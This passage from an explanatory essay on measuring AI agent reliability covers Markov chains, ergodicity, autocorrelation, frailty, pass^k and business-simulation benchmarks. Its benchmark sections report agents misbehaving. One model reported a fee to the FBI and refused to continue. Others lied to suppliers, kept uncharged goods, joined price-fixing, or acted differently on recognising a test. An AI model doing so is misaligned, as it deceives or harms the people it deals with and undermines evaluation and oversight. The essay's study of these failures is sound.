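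The same program checks whether the states leave something out by comparing a model that predicts the next state from the current one with a model that uses the last two. If the second model predicts sufficiently better, the chosen states are too coarse. On seven controlled sets of traces, the researchers fitted a chain to half the data and compared it with the other half. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than about five percentage points. They have not yet tried the method on raw records from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

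### A system that goes wrong and recovers

Many faults last for more than one task but eventually end. For example, an assistant may save a wrong note in its memory and make mistakes until something overwrites the note. A two-state Markov chain can model this. In the good state the system fails 0.1% of tasks, and in the bad state it fails 20%. After each task it moves from good to bad with probability 0.001 and from bad to good with probability 0.01.

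A good spell lasts 1,000 tasks on average and contains about one failure. A bad spell lasts 100 tasks and contains about 20. The system therefore has about 21 failures in every 1,100 tasks, a long-run rate of 1.9%. In terms of the stationary distribution, it spends $0.001/(0.001+0.01)=1/11$ of its time in the bad state, and

$$\rho=\tfrac{10}{11}\times0.1\%+\tfrac{1}{11}\times20\%\approx1.9\%.$$

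If a reset always puts the system in the good state, trials of one task each give a failure rate of 0.1%, while the long-run rate is 1.9%. The two rates differ even though the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, and therefore ergodic.

The ensemble average climbs from one figure to the other:

$$p_t=\rho-(\rho-0.001)\times0.989^{\,t-1},$$

where $0.989=1-0.001-0.01$. It is 0.27% at task 10, 1.3% at task 100 and practically 1.9% by task 500. Over the first 1,000 tasks a new deployment has about 17 failures on average, while an evaluator who multiplied the fresh-start rate by 1,000 would expect one.

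The *mixing time* is the number of steps until the probabilities of the states are within some small distance of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the mixing time of this chain is about 410 tasks. An evaluator could therefore run each test deployment for 410 tasks before starting to count failures, which would remove almost all the bias from the reset. But this estimates the long-run failure rate, and a customer who will use the system for only 50 tasks needs the average of $p_1$ to $p_{50}$.

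### How much a long run tells

An evaluator might instead watch one deployment for 10,000 consecutive tasks. This run would contain about 190 failures, but most would come from around nine bad spells, so the estimate would depend heavily on how many spells happened to occur and how long they lasted.

For a stationary Markov chain, Geyer gives the variance of an average over $n$ steps as approximately $\sigma^2/n$, where

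$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(X_t)+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{Cov}(X_t,X_{t+k}).$$

With independent tasks, every covariance is zero and only the first term remains. When covariances are positive, a failure makes later failures more likely, so the evaluator learns less from each new task.

In the two-state example, the first term is $0.0191\times0.9809\approx0.0187$. Two tasks that are $k$ steps apart are related only through the state, and their covariance is

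$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times\tfrac{1}{11}\times(0.20-0.001)^2\times0.989^k\approx0.00327\times0.989^k.$$

The first two factors are the shares of time in each state, and the bracket is the difference between the two failure rates. The last factor is the rate at which the chain forgets its state. Summing over all $k$ and doubling gives about 0.589, so

$$\sigma^2\approx0.0187+0.589\approx0.607.$$

This is about 32 times the variance for independent tasks. The 10,000 tasks, with their 190 failures, therefore carry about as much information on the failure rate as $10{,}000/32.4\approx310$ independent tasks with about six failures. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, but an evaluator who ignored the clustering would report 0.14.

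The factor of 32 is the *autocorrelation time*, and dividing the number of steps by it gives the *effective sample size*. According to notes from NYU's mathematics department, this time depends on the quantity being measured as well as on the process. For the share of tasks spent in the bad state, it would be about 181, which leaves the equivalent of 55 independent observations. Failures have a shorter autocorrelation time because much of their variation is random and independent from task to task. Geyer gives a similar example in which neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.99 and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent ones.

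Covariances offer another way to check for ergodicity. TU Berlin's *Ergodicity* explains that, for stationary processes, the time average approaches the mean if the covariance between distant observations fades to zero. Strictly, the covariance only has to average out to zero over long gaps, which is a slightly weaker requirement. The two-state system easily meets this requirement. In the half-and-half example, the covariance between any two tasks is 0.01 however far apart they are, because the kind of deployment affects both, so extending a run never brings its average closer to 10%.

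But an evaluator can't do this check with a single run. Within one half-and-half deployment of the failing kind, failures occur independently at 20%, so the covariances estimated from that run are close to zero and it would look like an ideal case. The evaluator can detect the lasting covariance only by comparing several runs and measuring each against their common average.

### Language models as Markov chains

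A language model that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time looks like a natural Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the text in the model's context window, the limited stretch of text the model can use. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, the number of states is huge but finite, on the order of $T^K$.

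They prove that this chain has one recurrent class and a unique stationary distribution. Contexts shorter than $K$ tokens are transient, because the text keeps growing until the window is full. After that, each new token pushes out the oldest. The model samples at a positive temperature (a setting that controls how random its choices are), so every token has some chance of coming next. The chain can therefore get from any full window to any other in exactly $K$ steps, by generating the second window's tokens in order, so the prompt makes no difference in the long run.

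The proof requires every token to have a positive probability. This condition fails if the model always picks the most likely token, or if its operator excludes unlikely tokens, as operators often do. Such a model could have several recurrent classes. For instance, a model that always follows A with A and B with B will repeat whichever it starts with forever. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) studies simple text generators with short memories and gives a related warning that token frequencies along one long text need not match the distribution the text was supposed to represent. Riis therefore uses collections of separate texts.

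The theorem also assumes that the model extends its own text without outside input. A deployed assistant receives messages from users and changes files outside its context window, and those belong in the state too. Even if the text has a single recurrent class, the whole deployment may not.

A bigger problem is time. Zekri and colleagues show that after $n$ tokens each transition probability is within

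$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1}$$

of its long-run value, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. In comparing their toy model with real language models, they set $\varepsilon$ to one in a million. But the probabilities of reaching all the possible windows add up to one, so the smallest can't exceed $1/T^K$. Even for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a short window of 1,000 tokens, that is about $10^{-4699}$. The formula then guarantees nothing within any feasible number of tokens. A real model may converge far sooner than the formula requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

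In their toy model, which has only two tokens and a window of three, the speed of convergence varies greatly with temperature. The model reached its stationary distribution in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and in 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps, although the theorem covers all three cases.

In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured transitions between larger states. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. In 20,000 attempts, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words. Of these, 630 formed a single connected class, in which the observed moves lead from each word to every other. The researchers conclude that the long-run distribution of words doesn't depend on the starting word. The other 15 words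 appeared as answers but never as prompts, so we can't tell from the data whether the model would have returned from them to the connected class.

Two other models behaved differently on the same task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13. When Claude was given "ATTITUDE", 98% of its roughly 3,500 attempts failed to produce a valid new word, and Gemini tended to alternate between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". So a connected class found for one model is weak evidence about another model, and weaker still about an agent with tools and files. Song and colleagues also didn't measure how a failure rate changes over a deployment.

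Formal ergodicity helps little when the mixing time is longer than the deployment's life, as in the half-and-half example with very rare switches. If the two-state system moved between its states a hundred times less often in both directions, its long-run failure rate would still be 1.9%, which implies 19 failures in 1,000 tasks. But 99% of new deployments would stay in the good state throughout those tasks and have about one failure each. The expected number is about two, because a few deployments would enter the bad state and could fail many times there. Multiplying the fresh-start rate by 1,000 would therefore give a more accurate forecast than using the long-run rate.

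### Non-ergodicity as an argument against machine intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human intelligence and its environment are complex, non-ergodic systems that mathematics can't adequately model. They point out that machine learning relies on deployment data having the same distribution as training data. If a non-ergodic process generates the data, they say, the two distributions will differ, and good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about the future.

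The last step is right about shifts in distribution, but a shift and non-ergodicity can each occur without the other. In Landgrebe and Smith's own example, a coin bet with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.6, wealth is non-ergodic, yet every toss has the same 50% chance of heads. There is therefore no shift between the past tosses used to train a learner and the later ones it predicts. Conversely, the two-state system is ergodic, but the mix of successes and failures after task 500 will be very different from the mix in a model's training data if that data comes only from each deployment's first ten tasks.

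A more charitable version of the argument would start from the fact that all training data come from one history of the world. If that history is non-ergodic, it can't reveal the average over all the histories that might have happened, but a forecaster only needs to predict how this history continues. A customer who has seen one half-and-half deployment fail 20% of 10,000 tasks can predict its next 10,000 quite well without knowing that other deployments never fail. The same holds for stationary processes in general, by the ergodic decomposition theorem.

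A process is much harder to predict when it isn't stationary and changes in ways its past doesn't indicate. Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as lacking a stable set of possible states, which is closer to this problem. But showing that a process is non-ergodic does not establish this separate claim.

A learner can still succeed without a guarantee. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks which sequences of data allow a learner to bring its long-run average error down to zero, without assuming that the data are independent or come from a stationary ergodic process. The answer is a condition on how often different kinds of case appear in the long run, and some non-ergodic processes meet it. An extreme example is a process that draws one case at random and repeats it forever. This process is non-ergodic, but a learner that has seen the right answer once can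 give it every time afterwards.

Hanneke also constructs a learning rule that succeeds on every sequence where any rule of its type can. The rule keeps adapting to new cases after training, without being told the right answers, and Hanneke proves that no rule that stops learning when training ends can do as well. These results show that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make learning impossible. They don't show that machines can learn whatever people can, because they assume a fixed correct answer for each case, and some processes defeat every learner.

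Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, non-ergodicity doesn't prevent a physical system from behaving intelligently, and their conclusion must depend on the separate premise that nobody can build an adequate model of what the brain does.

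## How a deployment changes as it runs

The two-state system in the previous section moved between a good and a bad condition with fixed probabilities, but it doesn't explain what makes a real deployment worse. An agent may build on its own earlier mistakes, fill its memory with false notes, or get stuck in a useless loop. Its developer may replace the underlying model, and its users may change what they ask for. Any of these can make the failure rate differ from the fresh-start rate, and each shows up differently in the records.

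### Mistakes that stay in the context

A language model generates its next output based on the text in its context window, which includes its earlier outputs. If an agent gets a balance wrong at step 5 and uses that balance at step 6, the result of step 6 will be wrong even if the agent does the new sum correctly. An earlier mistake may also make new mistakes more likely, because a model trained to continue text may follow text that contains mistakes with more mistakes.

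The second effect can grow quickly. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error on its first task, and each error left in the context adds one percentage point to that chance on every later task. The ensemble average at task $t$ is then

$$p_t=0.01\times1.01^{\,t-1},$$

which is 2.7% at task 100 and 7.2% at task 200. Over the first 200 tasks a deployment has 6.3 errors on average, while the fresh-start failure rate predicts two. About 13% of deployments have no errors at all in that time, although every deployment began in the same condition.

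In this example the *hazard*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays at 1%. Performance deteriorates only after the first error, so an evaluator who stops each run at its first failure will never see it happen. The evaluator has to let runs continue and compare the tasks before and after an error. If the context is responsible, clearing it should bring the error rate back down to 1%.

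Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether models get worse during a run, using nine models and 10,664 recorded runs. In three of the four kinds of task, the model followed a series of instructions to keep account balances, track a variable or edit a string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. In long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third of the run and 44% in the last third.

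Mittal concludes that the hazard rises, but these figures don't establish that, because they include steps taken after the first error. With a constant hazard of 3% per step and no recovery, a model would be right on 74% of tenth steps and 40% of thirtieth steps. Errors carried forward from earlier steps could therefore explain the entire decline, and Mittal reports that models rarely recovered after an error.

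The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and all the tasks were artificial. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Results for individual models look noisy. For example, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 7% of runs with four links but 33% with sixteen.

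Mittal's projections for longer tasks need even more care. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. With Mittal's mean reliability of 0.61 per step, this formula gives about 2% success on tasks of eight steps and practically zero on tasks of a hundred, but Mittal projects 42% and 24%.

Averaging over different models and tasks could explain the gap, because the mean of $r^8$ is larger than the eighth power of the mean of $r$. Suppose 24% of the combinations of model and task never fail a step, 27% get 95% of steps right, and the other 49% get 23% right. The mean reliability is then 0.61, and the average success rate comes within one percentage point of all five of Mittal's projections. Mittal mentions only the mean and the power law, so this explanation is a guess. If it is correct, the 42% is mostly an average of combinations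 that almost always succeed and combinations that almost always fail, so it poorly predicts how any one model will do on any one task.

Developers often shorten the context to save money, but in Mittal's tests this made the odds of success fall faster as the number of steps grew. With the full history available, the odds fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. They fell by 50% when the agent could see only recent turns and a carried-over record of the state. When Mittal put all the instructions into a single message, they fell by 33%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with the full history. Mittal infers that the number of dependent steps causes the decay, and that removing old text takes away intermediate work the model still needs.

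Longer tasks give indirect evidence about persistent errors. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. It scored 23,392 attempts, giving partial credit for each completed subtask. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

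Khanal and colleagues expect errors to persist because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". That may partly explain the software results, though longer programming tasks may also be harder from the first step. The document tasks suggest that length alone need not reduce performance much. Each attempt began in a fresh copy of the workspace, so nothing carried over from one task to the next.

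### Notes, stock and reputation

Clearing the context doesn't help if the agent has already saved its mistake somewhere else. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 48 runs, each simulating 365 days of managing an online shop. Each model ran three times under ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and three times under Hermes, which adds long-term memory, saved skills and code execution.

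In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 adopted the theory that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. The theory was false because each product in the simulation had independent demand. The shop went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, on day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in the shop, with 83 days to go. It corrected the error only after day 285 had passed. The false theory about products may have lasted longer because poor sales can have many causes, so no single event contradicted it as plainly.

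Unsold goods can accumulate in the same way as false notes. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that managed 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Between days 136 and 169, one agent using Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times. One product in the bundle had no sales in that period, yet the agent ordered 80 more units of it when the warehouse already held 2,158. The first unnecessary order costs little, but the warehouse charges daily rent on every unit.

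A trial that starts with blank notes and an empty warehouse can't reveal these failures. In a deployment's records, they appear as the same mistake repeated even after someone clears the conversation. On day 163 in AutoVend, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for more units of a product than the warehouse held. The simulator rejected them and the agent worked around the problem, but it made the same four requests on day 168. If the cause is a saved note, deleting the note should end the repetition.

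Some carried state lies entirely outside the agent. In MerchantBench, customers buy less from a shop with a poor rating, which the simulator calculates as

$$R=\frac{20\times4+\sum_j 2^{-a_j/30}\,v_j u_j}{20+\sum_j 2^{-a_j/30}\,v_j}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the score for order $j$, $v_j$ is its weight and $a_j$ is its age in days, so an order's influence halves every 30 days. A new shop has a rating of 4. A bad review has a score of 1 and a weight of 2, so if it is the shop's first result, the rating drops to $82/22\approx3.7$. This is below the threshold of 3.8, so demand for every product falls by a fifth. Without further orders, the rating takes about two weeks to climb back over the threshold, and restarting the agent with an empty memory would not speed this up.

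### Loops and acts that an agent cannot undo

An agent may also stop making progress. The best-known early examples come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each of nine models \$500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay a daily fee of \$2. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. Each model ran five times, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

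Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of \$2,218, while the one human participant finished with \$844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with \$476. Every model had runs that derailed, and Backlund and Petersson found that models rarely recovered.

Something trivial usually triggered the failure. A supplier gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. This produced an error that waiting a few hours would have solved. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing \$2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them.

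This pattern does not show up in averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs ended with a mean of \$572, but four of them failed within days without selling anything, so each of those must have finished with between \$476 and \$500. The fifth must then have finished with between about \$860 and \$955, which means no run came within \$70 of the mean.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the models failed because their context windows had filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. This is weak evidence because it compares nine averages and doesn't follow individual runs. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger context windows did worse, the opposite of what Mittal found.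 Shortening a context removes both old mistakes and useful work, so its effect probably depends on whether the agent has more need to forget the mistakes or remember the work.

These loops act like absorbing states, even if escape is possible in principle. Benchmark rules make other changes permanent. MerchantBench closes a shop when fines have used up its security deposit, and Vending-Bench ends a run after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. An operator gets little warning of either kind of change from the fresh-start failure rate, because a trial may record one failed delivery and stop just before hundreds of wasted days begin. To tell a loop from permanent damage, the operator can give the same accounts and stock to a freshly started agent. If the business then recovers, the original agent was stuck in a loop.

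Breakdowns in an agent's behavior are hard to detect automatically. Khanal and colleagues flag a "meltdown" when an agent's tool use suddenly becomes disorderly. They measure this by the entropy of its last few tool calls, which is high when the calls are spread over many tools. They found meltdowns in up to 19% of attempts by the strongest models, and attribute this to those models' more ambitious strategies. But repeated calls to the same tool have zero entropy, so this measure would miss an agent that only waits for the next day. A sustained drop in useful activity is a better sign of that kind of loop.

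### Whether newer models still derail

*Vending-Bench 2* extends the vending simulation to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It comes from Andon Labs, the company where Backlund and Petersson developed the original test. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of \$15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with \$11,182. Andon Labs says the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of deterioration.

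The leaderboard doesn't list worst runs, but its margins of error limit how bad they can be. GPT-6 Astra's margin is \$1,074. Of the usual ways to read such a margin, treating it as a standard error allows the most spread between runs. At the extreme, four runs end with the same amount and the fifth falls four standard errors below the average. So every GPT-6 Astra run must have finished with at least about \$11,200, and none collapsed. For Claude Opus 5, whose margin is \$2,094, the same calculation gives a minimum of only \$2,800, so one run could have been poor.

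Scores have risen since then. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon reached \$16,484 by mid-November, while Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with \$9,628. Claude recognized the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up. It also placed only small orders and bargained weakly, and Andon Labs attributes its poor result partly to an unwillingness to take risks. A long simulation can therefore mislead if the model acts differently when it suspects a test. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about \$63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so there is still plenty of room for better play.

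Other simulations show more variation between runs. The table gives the best setup in each. For the last two, the spread is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| Simulation | Runs per setup | Starting funds | Best average result | Spread for that setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | 5 | \$500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, \$2,218 | Worst run \$476 |
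| Vending-Bench 2, September 2026 | 5 | \$500 | GPT-6 Astra, \$15,515 | ±\$1,074 |
| MerchantBench, July 2026 | 3 | 3,000 yuan | Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, 59,460 yuan | 55% |
| AutoVend, October 2026 | 3 | 40,000 yuan | GPT-6.1 Sol, 309,350 yuan | 11% |

Qwen3.7-Max's three runs had a spread of 55%, so the worst run ended with at most about 41,000 yuan, roughly a third below the model's average. That average was 27% of what three human participants earned, none of whom had run an online shop before.

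Some of the MerchantBench runs came close to a derailment. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its shop couldn't recover, although it could still have taken useful action. It had two chances to act each day, and it did nothing with 355 of the remaining 523. More often, agents gradually became less active. Under ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its chances to act in the first quarter of the year and only 23% in the last.

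The AutoVend models are newer, and all 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. But in 13 of them, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the agents got worse, because weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed.

AutoVend also shows that identical deployments can diverge. All its runs used the same simulated world and random seed, so the differences came from the agents' decisions and the resulting sales. Kimi K3's final assets still had a coefficient of variation of 46%. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a business for a simulated year five times, and it also uses fixed rules for customers and suppliers to remove outside noise.

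Outright collapse therefore seems to have become rare among the strongest models, at least in vending simulations. Weaker models still fail badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists an average final balance of \$35 for Grok 4.3, which started with \$500. Strong models have subtler problems. *RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, lists the lack of a consistent long-term policy among its recurring failures. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system but spent hours farming potatoes after an explosion.

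### Changes that come from outside

A deployment can also change because someone updates the model while its memory, files and customers stay in place. Andon Labs' tests of successive models suggest what such an update might do. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol did, and also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games against other agents, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. An update can therefore introduce a kind of failure that never appeared in earlier trials, or remove one that appeared often.

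The two Claude models also ended the year with different average balances, \$11,182 for Opus 5 and \$9,235 for Opus 5.5. But the gap is smaller than the margin of error for Opus 5 alone, so it could be due to chance.

An update changes the fresh-start failure rate, so an evaluator can detect the change by running new trials on the new version. New trials don't detect accumulated damage, such as false notes in an old deployment, because they start without it. An operator whose deployments began at different times can also look for the difference in their records, because an update affects all of them on the same date, while accumulated damage tends to appear when each reaches a similar age.

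Tools and suppliers can change too. MerchantBench models this with price rises, withdrawn products and shipping delays, but each disruption ends after one to four weeks because the designers wanted to avoid lasting drift. A real supplier may close permanently, and a software company may change an interface for good. After a permanent change, the old failure rate may never return. The process is then not stationary, and a year of good results before the change is weak evidence about the year after it.

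Demand in MerchantBench changes over the year, following real sales records, and the human participants adapted to it. In June, their typical product was more in demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December and January the figure was above 80%. Most models improved less, or less consistently.

Users may also change in response to the assistant. If customers begin with simple invoices and send harder ones as they come to trust it, its failure rate will rise even though the assistant is as good as before. The operator can check by giving it some of the old invoices again. If the failure rate on those hasn't changed, the rise comes from the new mix of tasks.

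### When carried state helps

A deployment can also improve with use, in which case the fresh-start rate overstates how often it will fail. Suppose there are 20 unusual kinds of invoice, each appearing in 0.1% of tasks, and an agent fails each kind only the first time it meets it. The fresh-start failure rate is 2%, so an evaluator would expect 20 failures in 1,000 tasks. But the rate at task $t$ is $2\%\times0.999^{\,t-1}$, which falls to 0.7% by task 1,000. A deployment has 12.6 failures on average over those tasks, and can never have more than 20, however long it runs.

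Real agents do learn some things this way. In its best Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human participant didn't discover. A derailed agent can also use old records to recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early in one run, but more than 800 messages later it reread a delivery email and noticed it had tried to stock the machine before the email arrived. It then restocked and made some sales.

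In MerchantBench, final assets averaged over the eight models were 53% higher under Hermes than under ReAct, and seven of the eight models did better with Hermes. In 17 of the 24 Hermes runs, the agent wrote down its own instructions for running the shop. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all three of its runs, revised each set of instructions 7 to 15 times, and used each set at least ten times. But Hermes also provides tools for planning and running code, so the improvement may not come from memory alone.

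By contrast, Khanal and colleagues found that adding memory either made no difference or lowered scores on long tasks for all ten models. Each attempt ended after one task, whereas an agent that runs a shop for a year has far more chances to reuse a lesson. The effect of memory also depends on what the agent writes down, as the false theory about removing products showed.

Newer models may make better use of a long history. In *GPT-6 Astra*, early testers at Latent.Space (2026) reported that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This is an impression from practical work, not a controlled comparison, but the thread was far longer than a typical Vending-Bench run of 25 million tokens.

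Improvement and deterioration can also happen in the same deployment. In AutoVend, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned more gross profit late in the simulation than early on, but higher costs for storage and visits to the machines cancelled most of the gain. An operator who tracked only net profit would have seen little change and missed both trends.

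## Lasting differences between deployments, and how to tell them from change over time

If older deployments fail less often than new ones, they may have learned from experience, as some agents in the shop simulations did. But the failure rate can also decline when no deployment changes, because the worst ones fail early and drop out of the count. The difference matters to an operator considering wiping an agent's memory, which would destroy whatever the agent has learned but do little harm if it has learned nothing.

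### The worst deployments fail first

Suppose 500 deployments have a hazard of 20% at every task and another 500 have a hazard of 2%. A randomly chosen deployment has an 11% chance of failing its first task. After ten tasks, about 54 of the worse deployments have still not failed, along with about 409 of the better ones. The hazard among these survivors is

$$\frac{54\times20\%+409\times2\%}{54+409}\approx4.1\%.$$

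The hazard has fallen from 11% to 4.1%, although no deployment has improved. Statisticians call an unobserved, lasting difference of this kind *frailty*. The term comes from the study of human mortality, where the frailest people tend to die first and leave a hardier population behind.

Frailty can even hide deterioration. Suppose each deployment's hazard is multiplied by 1.05 with every task, so that it is 63% higher at task 11 than at task 1. The hazard among survivors still falls, from 11% to 5.2%.

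In the original example, 4.1% is the correct forecast of failure at the next task for a deployment picked at random from the survivors. Replacing that survivor with a new deployment would raise the chance of failure to 11%. Wiping the survivor's memory would not change its hazard if the hazard depends on something the wipe doesn't affect, such as its permissions or the kind of work its owner sends.

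To find out whether deployments are improving, the operator can let them continue after a failure and record failures on every task. If failures don't alter the hazards, about 110 of the 1,000 deployments will fail task 11, the same number as failed task 1. If each deployment has instead learned enough to lower its own hazard from 11% to 4.1%, only about 41 will fail. This comparison is impossible when the first failure ends a deployment, as it did for the delivery robot. The operator then has only the times of first failures, which fit both explanations equally well.

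Another check compares two separate blocks of tasks in each deployment. In this example, the shares of tasks failed in two blocks of 20 have a correlation of about 0.64 across deployments. If all deployments had the same constant hazard, the correlation would be zero. A temporary fault can also produce a correlation, but that correlation fades as the blocks move further apart. Correlation from frailty persists, as the covariance does in the half-and-half example.

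### A fault that followed the same users

Deployments of one model can differ because of the equipment that runs it. On August 5, 2025, a routing fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The fault affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change made it worse on August 29, and at its peak on August 31 it affected 16%.

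The routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and was below 0.0004% on Google's.

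The peak of 16% is an average, like the 0.1% failure rate in the example of the 10,000 customers, and the misrouted messages behind it could have been spread evenly across users or fallen mostly on a few. Sticky routing concentrated them on fewer users, but we can't tell how strongly, because Anthropic gives the share of users with at least one misrouted message but not how many each of them had.

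Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs overlapped with the routing fault and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to reflect random variation in quality.

A lasting difference can also begin partway through a session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change meant to save money when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change should have cleared the model's older reasoning once, but because of a bug it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug did not affect sessions that had never been idle that long.

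A test that always starts a new session and runs without a break would never encounter this fault. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, who needed over a week to find the cause. Anyone who compared only the latest turns in the records would see an affected session as permanently worse than the others. Comparing its turns before and after the idle hour would show that the session had changed.

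### Repeated attempts at the same task

Tasks also differ in lasting ways. If a model attempts each task once and succeeds on 80% of them, it may always solve those tasks and never solve the others, or it may have an 80% chance on every task. These cases can be distinguished by *pass^k*, the probability that $k$ independent attempts at the same task all succeed. Averaged over tasks, pass^8 is 80% in the first case and $0.8^8\approx17\%$ in the second.

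Two attempts per task are enough to estimate how much the tasks differ. If $p$ is the chance of success on a given task, pass^1 is the mean of $p$ and pass^2 is the mean of $p^2$, so

$$\text{pass}^2-(\text{pass}^1)^2=\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The variance is 0.16 if the model always or never solves each task, and zero if every task has the same odds.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made five attempts at each task with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 from a simulated airline's customer service. Where possible they set the temperature to zero, so that differences between attempts came from sources such as rounding in the computation and not from deliberate random sampling. Their measure of consistency is

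$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. It equals 1 if every task always has the same outcome, even if that outcome is failure.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, which makes their attempts vary more.

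Apart from sampling error, $C$ equals $1-4(\text{pass}^1-\text{pass}^2)$. For a model with 80% average success, $C$ is 1 if the model always or never solves each task, and 0.36 if it has the same chance of solving every task. Estimating $C$ from five attempts per task tends to overestimate it. A task with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of zero but scores 0.2 on average, so the models were probably somewhat less consistent than their scores suggest.

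Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models were sensitive to rewordings of the same instruction. A benchmark can average results over different wordings, but a customer may keep the same instructions for months. If the model handles that wording badly, the customer's deployment will perform worse than others for as long as the instructions stay in place.

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail easy questions, but they often fail the same ones repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each question six times. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance that four attempts at each of a family's four questions all succeed.

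To estimate pass^4 from six attempts, Kelly and colleagues calculate the share of possible groups of four attempts that contain only successes. If five of the six attempts succeed, 5 of the 15 possible groups contain only successes, which gives an estimate of 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

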